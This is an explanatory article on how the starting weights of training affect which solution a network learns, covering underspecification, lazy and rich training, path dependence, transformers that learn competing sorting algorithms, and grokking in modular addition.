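# How the starting point of fine-tuning affects which solution a model learns

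## Why the training data leaves the solution open

The starting point of a training run, or its initialisation, is the set of values that a model's weights have when the run begins. Large models go through several runs in a row, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Usually many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but models with those settings can behave quite differently on inputs unlike the training data. The starting point helps determine which setting a run reaches. This matters to AI developers because they train language models to behave well on a limited set of examples, then rely on that behaviour in situations the examples do not cover.

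### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It might take an image and output a label, or take text and predict the next word. To train it, a developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets in the training data. For an output f and a target y, a common choice is half the squared error, ½(f − y)². Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight increases, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far the weights move. In practice, most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

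Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge general dataset and starts from random weights. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as labelled medical scans or sample replies from a helpful assistant. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, point out that fine-tuning a network and training it from scratch on the same data minimise the same loss and differ only in where the weights start. Yet in a case they cite, pretraining an image network on unlabelled photographs raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 94% to 98%. This gain would not occur if the loss had a single best solution and gradient descent always found it.

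### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives this situation its general name. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on new in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. These models are behaviourally equivalent in-distribution, but they may disagree on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

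Underspecification is a different problem from a misleading dataset. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a model had to use them to get the best possible score, and two training runs would produce the same defect. When the problem is underspecification, a model can get the best score without the defect, so the defect may appear in some training runs and not others.

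D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with a five-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with a ten-day period. They fitted the model by gradient descent from various initial values of D. The fits matched the early data equally well, but their forecast peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

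Large networks show the same pattern, though unevenly. The group trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, 0.3 on images with altered brightness, and 2.4 on heavily pixelated images. The training data can therefore determine a model's behavior well on one kind of unfamiliar input and poorly on another, and it is hard to tell which from the ordinary test score.

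### What counts as the starting point

Experiments on "the starting point" vary three different things, and mixing them up makes the results hard to compare.

The inherited weights come from pretraining and hold whatever the model has already learned. The debate about whether aligned behaviour carries over mainly concerns these weights.

A developer may add new weights to a pretrained model, either as a classifier head, which turns internal features into labels, or as an adapter, such as the small trainable matrices of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The developer has to choose initial values for these weights, and Kumar and colleagues found that the choice matters a good deal. Across ten tests with shifted data, fine-tuning all the weights along with a randomly initialised head gave 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution (OOD). Training only the head on top of frozen features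 gave 83% and 66%. While a random head is still wrong, its errors also change the pretrained features, but only in the directions that the training inputs span. Features for unfamiliar inputs stay roughly as they were, and the head no longer matches them. Kumar and colleagues then trained the head alone before fine-tuning everything. OOD accuracy rose by about ten points over ordinary fine-tuning, from the same pretrained weights and the same data. The advantage of leaving the features alone depended on good pretrained features and a large shift.

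The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. It sets the initial values of any untrained weights and the order of the examples, so an experiment that varies the seed usually varies both. Order matters because a step on batch A changes the weights, which changes the gradient on batch B. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) notes that the order of examples can change which basin training ends in, where a basin is a low-loss region of weight space separated from others by higher loss. Optimisers can also carry running averages of past gradients from one training phase to the next, and *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises published reports for often omitting whether the developers reset them.

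In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues separated the effect of inherited weights from that of the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained BERT, a text model with 340 million weights, five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 fine-tuned models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They varied much more in how closely their answers followed occupational gender statistics, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations. The published F statistic of 7.9 implies that the pretraining run accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that correlation and the fine-tuning seed for most of the rest. This split is a rough estimate because there were only five pretraining runs.

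### Two features that always agree

A linear model with two weights, which computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is enough to show how the starting point can determine which solution the model learns. The feature x₁ might represent the shape of a cow in a photograph and x₂ the grass behind it, with 1 for present and −1 for absent. Every training photograph shows a cow on grass, so the input is always (1, 1), and the target is 1.

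Any pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits these data perfectly. On a graph the pairs form a straight line. The gradient of the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² is (w₁ + w₂ − 1) times (1, 1), which means that each step changes both weights by the same amount. From (0.8, 0), with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.82, 0.02), then to (0.836, 0.036), and settle at (0.9, 0.1). This path meets the line of solutions at a right angle, so it ends at the fitting solution nearest to the start. A photograph of a cow on a beach, (1, −1), then reveals the difference between starts:

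| Start | End of training | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | −0.8 |

The output on (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, and training never changes that difference at all.

The result holds for any linear model with squared loss and more weights than independent examples. Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the targets as y and the starting weights as w₀. Gradient descent with a small enough step ends at

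w = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀).

The bracket contains the errors that the starting weights make on the training data. X⁺, the pseudoinverse of X, converts those errors into the smallest change of weights that removes them. In the cow example, X⁺ splits the error equally between the two weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, explain why training makes this smallest change. Every gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that the inputs span. The same argument applies to SGD, so in a linear model the order of the examples does not affect the end point. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks*, write the end point as the sum of the smallest solution that fits the data and the component of w₀ orthogonal to all the training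 inputs, which training does not change. They note that choosing the starting weights therefore lets someone choose which fitting solution training reaches.

Which solution counts as nearest depends on the optimiser, though. Some optimisers multiply each weight by a factor at every step instead of adding to it. In the cow example, both weights get the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and a start at (0.4, 0.1) leads to (0.8, 0.2). Ordinary gradient descent would reach (0.65, 0.35) from the same start. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that these multiplicative methods also end at the nearest solution, but under a different measure of distance. They also show that for some other optimisers, even the step size changes the end point.

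### A few examples that disagree

The training data could also include a share p = 0.02 of photographs that show a cow on a beach, input (1, −1), with the target −1. This target is odd for a cow detector but would make sense if the developer wanted to detect grass. Only the weights (0, 1) would then fit all the data, so with enough training every starting point would lead to them.

It takes a while, however. With the loss averaged over all examples and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining error in the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.98 = 0.804. For the difference w₁ − w₂, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.996. After 50 steps the error in the sum has all but vanished, while about 82% of the start's influence on the difference remains. After 1,000 steps about 2% remains. In terms of the output on (1, −1), where the correct answer is −1:

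| Start | After 50 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.18 | −0.98 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.47 | −0.97 |
| (0, 0.8) | −0.84 | −1.00 |

At step 50, the model that started at (0.8, 0) is right on 98% of its training data and has the wrong sign on the other 2%. A developer who looked only at average performance might well stop training there. The effect of the starting point therefore depends on when training stops as well as on what the data leave undetermined, because the model changes slowly in a direction that few examples affect.

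### Lazy and rich training

In the linear model, the features x₁ and x₂ are fixed, and training changes only their weights. A neural network computes its own features from the raw input, using weights that also change during training. The directions that the data affect at step 1 may therefore differ from those they affect at step 1,000. No general formula like the one above predicts the end point, so experiments are needed to find it.

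Theory does cover two extremes, the lazy regime and the rich regime. In the lazy regime, the features barely change. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines it as training in which the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. An input's features are then the gradients of the network's output at the starting weights. The nearest-solution formula applies again, with those gradients as the rows of X and the outputs measured relative to the network's initial ones. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that very wide two-layer networks can come close to this behaviour, even on inputs outside the training data. In the rich regime, training relearns the features. Practical networks seem to need at least some of this. The performance of standard image networks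 fell to the level of some classical linear methods when Chizat and colleagues pushed them towards lazy training.

Which regime a run falls into depends partly on the initialisation scale, the typical size of the random starting weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out exactly for a small network in which the effective weight on each feature is a difference of two squares, u² − v². Both u and v start at the same value α, so the network initially outputs zero on every input, whatever α is. With a large α, training finds the fitting solution whose effective weights have the smallest sum of squares. As α shrinks towards zero, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few features. For example, if the only training input is (2, 1), with target 2, the large start leads to effective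 weights of (0.8, 0.4) and the tiny one to (1, 0). The two networks computed the same function before training and agree on the training data afterwards, but they output 0.4 and 0 on the input (0, 1). They differ because each of u and v changes at a rate proportional to its current size. From a tiny start, the weight on the stronger feature grows fast enough to fit the data before the weight on the weaker one has grown much.

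The relative size of the weights in different layers matters as well as their overall scale. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) stresses that differences between layers can produce lazy training even when all the weights are small. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a simple network that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. The network's output is reset to zero before fine-tuning, so only the internal features carry over. In the lazy case that depends on pretraining, fine-tuning minimises the sum of each squared weight divided by the strength that pretraining gave the same feature. A given weight therefore adds less to the sum when it is on a feature that pretraining made strong. In the cow example, pretrained strengths of 0.8 for shape and 0.2 for grass give final weights of (0.8, 0.2). Very large initial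 weights remove this effect and give an even split, whatever the pretraining. There is also a rich case, in which fine-tuning favours a small set of features regardless of pretraining, and an intermediate case that combines some reuse with some relearning, although it is mathematically impossible to have both in full.

Anguita and colleagues tested the idea on an image network that they pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two others, using fifty random pairs. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, although the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. The effect is a little surprising because the researchers set those random weights before pretraining, yet the choice still affected what the network learned during fine-tuning.

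Whether training erases the effect of the starting weights can depend on the optimiser and its settings. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different scales. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, the networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending the training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left this gap essentially unchanged. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight, cut the gap to 4.3 points under otherwise similar conditions. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe removed it, using a larger learning rate and weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step.

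The cow example suggests why extra passes alone did so little. If no photograph shows a cow off the grass, nothing in the data acts on w₁ − w₂, and further steps leave it unchanged. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step of size η. The total shrinkage therefore depends on λ times the sum of all the step sizes, which is one of the measures of elapsed training that Das and colleagues propose in place of the number of passes. Their experiments concern the scale of random weights and accuracy on familiar kinds of images, so they don't establish whether a pretrained model's dispositions fade in the same way. In theory, very long training can also remove the effect of the starting point. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that with the usual classification losses, even a model with large initial weights eventually reaches the rich solution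 if training never stops.

### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) brought these questions to AI alignment in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. Under high path dependence, the circuits (groups of weights that together carry out some subtask) that form early differ from run to run and persist to the end of training, so small changes early on can alter how the final model generalises. Under low path dependence, different runs produce much the same model, and late training often replaces early circuits with better ones. One possible cause is grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data.

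Path dependence matters mainly because it affects whether a check made during training still holds at the end. Suppose researchers inspect a model halfway through training, while it is still simple enough to understand, and find that it answers honestly. There is a good chance that this finding still holds for the finished model if path dependence is high, but a late reorganisation of the model may remove that honesty if path dependence is low. High path dependence also has a drawback, since two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe could end up with models that differ in alignment.

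Hebbar and Hubinger did not say which picture is right, and commenters on their post disagreed. One would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures. Another thought that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not. The two-weight model supports the second view, at least on a small scale. When no photographs conflict, the result of checking the output on (1, −1) at any step holds for the rest of training. When 2% of the photographs conflict, the output on that input for a model that starts at (0.8, 0) is still positive at step 50, but it changes sign around step 147 and ends close to −1.

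## A transformer that learns one of two sorting algorithms

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to sort numbers. They repeated the training many times, using the same lists in the same order and changing only the initial weights. The trained models sorted perfectly at the length they had trained on, but only some of them could sort longer lists.

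Earlier work found similar differences but isolated the cause less clearly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds. At many model sizes, accuracy on numbers longer than those in training fell into a high cluster and a low one. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) also reports large differences between seeds, and attributes them to some mixture of initial weights and data order. In the sorting experiment, only the initial weights could have caused the differences.

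### The task and the model

The input is a list of K different whole numbers between 1 and N, followed by a separator. The model then writes the same numbers from smallest to largest, one at a time. Given 7, 3, 12, 5, it should write 3, 5, 7, 12. After writing 5, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 5, which is 7. The difference between these two numbers, here 2, is called the gap.

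To find the next number, the model uses attention, which lets one position in a sequence collect information from others. An attention layer computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for each position i that it can see. The score of position i is the dot product eᵢ = q·kᵢ. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

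αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ).

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. If only two positions are visible and their scores are 3 and 1, they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A small conventional network, called an MLP, then processes each position separately. The attention layer and the MLP each add their output to the position's existing vector instead of replacing it, so a model can still run after someone removes an attention layer.

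Gatmiry and colleagues used transformers with two layers, each with a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values), although one layer is enough to sort. They left out positional encodings, the inputs that mark each item's place in the list, because a model that relies on absolute positions fails at positions that were absent from training. They trained most of the models on lists of 16 numbers, using 4,096 new lists at each of 60,000 steps. These models reached 100% accuracy early, and their loss continued to fall to near zero.

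### Two solutions with the same score

The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained model. Some models still sorted perfectly, others sorted almost no lists correctly, and very few fell in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first kind single-stage and the second kind two-stage. Every model needed its first attention layer to sort correctly.

In a single-stage model, attention goes mostly to the correct next number but also to several larger ones. The model sometimes writes the correct number even when a wrong one gets the most attention. The researchers therefore suspect that attention only picks out candidates and that the MLPs choose among them. In a two-stage model, the second attention layer does most of the selecting. At typical gaps, it attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer.

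The single-stage and two-stage models scored the same on lists of 16 numbers, but only the two-stage models remained almost perfect on longer lists.

### Why longer lists separate them

The numbers in a longer list lie closer together. The average gap in a random list is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and a fraction K/N of the gaps are exactly 1. For numbers up to 256, this gives:

| List length | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 |
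|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A training list of 16 numbers contains about one gap of 1 on average, but training lists almost never contain many numbers close together. A run uses about 250 million lists, and the chance that a given list consists of 16 consecutive numbers is about 2 in 10²³. Two-stage models can sort such a list, but single-stage models cannot, even at the training length.

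This resembles the cow example with a few conflicting photographs, except that the conflicting cases are now so rare that they never appear in training. Training on longer lists made them more common and, as expected, improved the models' accuracy on them. Gatmiry and colleagues found that single-stage models trained on lists of 32 chose the correct next number 89% of the time on fully consecutive lists, while those trained on lists of 64 made no errors. But large gaps became rare in the longer training lists, and the models started to fail on large gaps instead.

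Two-stage models seem to handle crowded lists better because their layers specialise by gap size. At a gap of 1, most of them still chose the right number after the researchers removed the second attention layer, so the first layer was enough. At larger gaps, the first layer attended less to the unsorted numbers and more to the separator and to numbers that the model had already written. The researchers also forced each attention layer in turn to attend to a chosen number, and checked whether the model then wrote it. For the first layer, they changed only the route that bypasses the second. At a gap of 1, either layer could determine the output, though the extent varied a lot between seeds. By a gap of 20, changing the first layer's direct route had almost no effect, while changing the second layer's attention made the model write the chosen number nearly every time.

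At intermediate gaps, the layers may work together. The researchers set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the one they had chosen, up to about 300. They interpret the first layer's choice as an upper limit that leaves the second layer fewer numbers to rank. This would help explain the second layer's accuracy, but the pattern broke down at very small gaps, which matter most in long lists. The evidence that the layers specialise is therefore more relevant to the failure on long lists.

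Other experiments have found the same weakness. Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, trained transformers to sort up to eight numbers and found that they confused close numbers such as 53 and 54, and that their attention became blurred on longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two problems because longer lists contain more close numbers. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a six-layer transformer to sort four numbers written out digit by digit. It sorted lists drawn like the training data perfectly, but when all four numbers shared their first three digits, its accuracy on the last digit stalled at around 70%.

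### Steering the outcome

Gatmiry and colleagues could also decide in advance which solution a model would learn, by making the initial weights of one layer slightly larger than those of the other. They used numbers up to 128 and trained 100 seeds in each condition:

| Initial scale, layer 1 | Initial scale, layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
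| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

The steered models mostly generalised as their type would suggest, but some two-stage models did worse on long lists when the second layer started too large. The worst of them seemed to rely more on the second layer and to divide the work less by gap size. The removal test therefore identifies a family of solutions that can still differ from one another.

The researchers hypothesize that a layer with larger initial weights develops first because it gets larger gradients at the start. If the first layer has the larger initial weights, it may solve the task before the second attention layer becomes useful. The second attention layer of a single-stage model almost never attends to the number that the model is about to write, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

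The part about gradients is questionable. These models were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which cancels much of any difference in gradient size. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) also shows that in simple two-layer networks, large weights in the later layer can make the earlier layer learn faster. Transformer layers are connected differently, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it means a layer's own scale is an unreliable guide to how early it will develop.

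The idea that an early lead can last has better theoretical support. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, studied a network of eight neurons that all computed the same function at the start. Doubling a neuron's output weight and halving its input weights leaves that function unchanged but alters how the neuron learns. When all eight neurons had the same ratio of output to input weights, they shared the task equally. But if one had a much higher ratio, it learned the whole task and the others' contributions shrank to zero. As it learned, the prediction error fell, leaving little error to drive changes in the others. Both versions of the network ended up computing the same function, however, so the starting weights affected only which neurons computed it.

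The step size might also matter. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that when a network has several parallel pathways, small steps let the fastest one take over. Large steps keep the error from vanishing, which gives slower pathways time to grow.

### Overall scale, vocabulary and width

Changing the scale of both layers together had a less regular effect. With very small initial weights, about half of the models were two-stage, and with very large ones nearly all were single-stage. In between, the more common solution varied from scale to scale with no clear trend.

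The overall scale of the initial weights had a clearer effect when Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained transformers to apply two operations in a row, such as "subtract 2" and then "subtract 8" (*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, 2024). For that pair they deliberately taught a wrong total of −6, and they left the reverse order out of training. On the reverse order, models with small initial weights tended to answer −10, which is what the separate operations give, while models with larger initial weights tended to copy the exception and answer −6. Small initial weights therefore favoured the general rule in that task, but they did not reliably favour the sorting solution that generalises.

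The difficulty of the task and the size of the model also affect which sorting solution a model learns. Nearly all models were single-stage when trained on numbers up to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Wider models, which represent each number with a longer vector, were more likely to be single-stage. With numbers up to 256, every model was two-stage at a width of 32 and none was at a width of 80, with even odds at around 61. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that a model uses its second layer when the task is hard relative to its capacity. The random seed affected the type of solution only at widths between 32 and 80.

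### When the simpler solution generalises better

The same researchers trained the two-layer model to find the smallest number in a list, which is the first step of sorting. The training lists again had 16 numbers, but the numbers now went up to 4,096 and could repeat. Some models again used the second attention layer and some did not, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

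The two kinds of model fail on different inputs. Two-stage models have trouble when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models handle these lists better but do worse with duplicates, perhaps because the attention on the copies adds up. If the minimum has score a₁ and n copies of the next number each have score a₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies combined only if a₁ − a₂ > log n. This margin is about 2.8 for 16 copies and 5.5 for 256. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a related limit. When a transformer has a fixed vocabulary, the attention on any single item must approach zero as the list grows without bound. The sorting task avoids this limit because its numbers never repeat, so a list can be no longer than the vocabulary.

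A third task was making change. Given a set of coin values and a target, the model repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits and writes down what is left. With coins of 1, 4 and 9 and a target of 14, it should write 5, 1, 0. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the correlation was weaker, and the models varied continuously instead of forming two clear groups. For both extra tasks, the researchers chose settings that would produce both kinds of solution, so the proportions of each can't be generalized.

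Simpler solutions do not always generalise better, though people often assume they do. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) discusses image classifiers that rely on the water in the background because it is an easy cue, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks for which the usual preference for simple functions is not ideal. If simpler means using fewer attention layers, the simpler solution is worse for sorting but better for finding a minimum, a closely related task. Predicting which solution will generalise requires knowing which inputs each one gets wrong and whether those inputs will become more common.

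### More layers and more heads

Deeper models can also learn different solutions. Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from 50 seeds. When all the layers had the same initial scale, each model needed its first two, first three or all four attention layers. When they halved the initial scale of the last three layers, 14 of the 50 models used only the first attention layer. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while the models that used more layers succeeded.

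Adding a second attention head to each layer removed the problem. Single-stage models now sorted longer lists too, although whether a model used its second layer could still depend on the seed. Even one-layer models sorted longer lists if they had two heads. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found that the heads of a one-layer sorting model often split the range of numbers between them, which might explain why a second head helps. Language models normally have many heads per layer, so this failure may not occur in them.

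The models were also tiny, and all started from random weights. Gatmiry and colleagues did not test whether a model that had learned one sorting method would keep it during further training.

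## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

The sorting models showed no sign of switching from one solution to the other after they had fitted the training data. However, small networks that learn modular addition often first reach a solution that fails on new inputs, then much later replace it with one that works. Researchers can use this delayed switch, called grokking, to measure how long the influence of the starting weights lasts.

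### The task and the delay

Modular addition gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p, so with p = 7, adding 5 and 4 gives 2. The table of sums has p² entries, or 12,769 for p = 113. Researchers train a network on some of the entries and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size, so it has to learn how the numbers relate before it can fill in the missing sums.

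Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking* that accuracy on held-out entries could rise from chance to 100% well after a network had fitted its training data. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), they had accidentally trained a small network for far longer than usual.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example with p = 31 and 40% of the table held out. The standard networks got every training sum right after about 100 passes through the data, but their accuracy on the held-out sums passed 95% only after 1,220 to 1,450 passes. For most of the time in between, the networks had memorised the training sums but could solve few of the held-out ones.

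### Why a large start causes a delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the norm. It is high for very small weights and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data near its starting point, at a norm where it generalises badly. The training loss then hardly changes the weights, so the network has to wait for weight decay to shrink them into the middle range. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, so halving them takes about 690 steps even if nothing opposes the shrinkage. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and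 molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) offers a second explanation, in which the network first fits the data with nearly fixed initial features (lazy training) and only later learns features that suit the task. The two explanations are compatible, since large initial weights tend to make training lazy. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, found that grokking did not occur when they froze the embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers, at their random starting values.

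Later measurements confirm that weight decay matters but suggest that simple shrinkage does not determine how long generalisation takes. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 combinations of settings on small networks. Nearly all runs grokked with a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did so within 150,000 steps at 0.1. Kataria also tracked the weight norm in 20 runs. In all 14 that had a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation, the norm fell during the delay, to a median of 42% of its earlier value. But doubling the weight decay shortened the time to generalisation by only about a third, whereas simple shrinkage would have halved it. Doubling the training data cut the time to about a quarter.

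Salah and Yevick varied the scale of the initial weights and found that the delay before generalisation grew almost linearly with that scale. If the weights simply shrank by the same fraction at each step, the delay would grow more slowly, because each doubling of the initial scale would add the same number of steps. One possible reason for the faster growth is that the gradient opposes any shrinkage that would spoil the memorised answers.

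Model size also affects whether generalisation is delayed at all. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division and measured how long they took to generalise. They then measured how long models of the same size took to fit an equal amount of data with random labels, which a model can only memorise. Small models generalised faster than they could memorise, so they showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. Larger models memorised faster. Consistent grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal.

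Weight decay appears to work by removing weight that the training data do not constrain. A network that has memorised its training sums has many directions like w₁ − w₂ in the cow example, along which small weight changes leave the training outputs the same. Sager and colleagues measured how much weight remained in these directions under nine training methods. It averaged 5 to 9 for methods that led to grokking and 26 to 135 for methods that led only to memorisation. The latter methods did not follow the true gradient of the loss, so their updates could keep weight in those directions despite the decay. This measure separates the two groups of methods well, but it does not predict which runs of a single method will generalise.

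### Adding numbers by rotation

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained transformer calculates sums it has never seen. It represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. With p = 7, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

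The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the correct answer. The whole number k is the frequency. At k = 2, each number is twice as far round the circle as at k = 1. A network usually adds up the scores from several frequencies, and for this reason researchers call the method a Fourier algorithm. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, two frequencies give:

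| Candidate answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The same few circles work for every entry in the table, so the network doesn't need separate weights for each sum. This fits a theory that Sager and colleagues cite, in which weight decay favours the generalising solution because it produces larger scores for a given weight norm.

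### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described a second one, the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs' points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies either at half the sum of the two angles or in exactly the opposite direction, and doubling its angle gives the position of the answer in both cases. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily.

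The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. This distance is small when the two numbers are almost opposite each other. With p = 7, both 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 give 2, but their scores for the correct answer differ:

| Sum | Clock, any k | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
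| 3 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

A Pizza network therefore relies on several frequencies, so that some work well on inputs where others are weak. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

The researchers could switch networks between the two methods by changing the architecture. Networks with fixed, equal attention learned the Pizza, and networks with ordinary attention learned the Clock. The transition between these settings was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed attention closer to the ordinary kind to learn the Clock. The researchers also say in the paper's summary that small changes to the initial weights can change the algorithm, but their main experiments varied attention and width, so those experiments are weak evidence about the effect of the starting point. There may be more than two methods.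 Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the researchers left the rest, including some that arranged the numbers along a line, for future study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They analysed all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. Just after the attention layer, each neuron's input is roughly

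cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the group represents only the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. These sums fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the group keeps the two angles separate, and its possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

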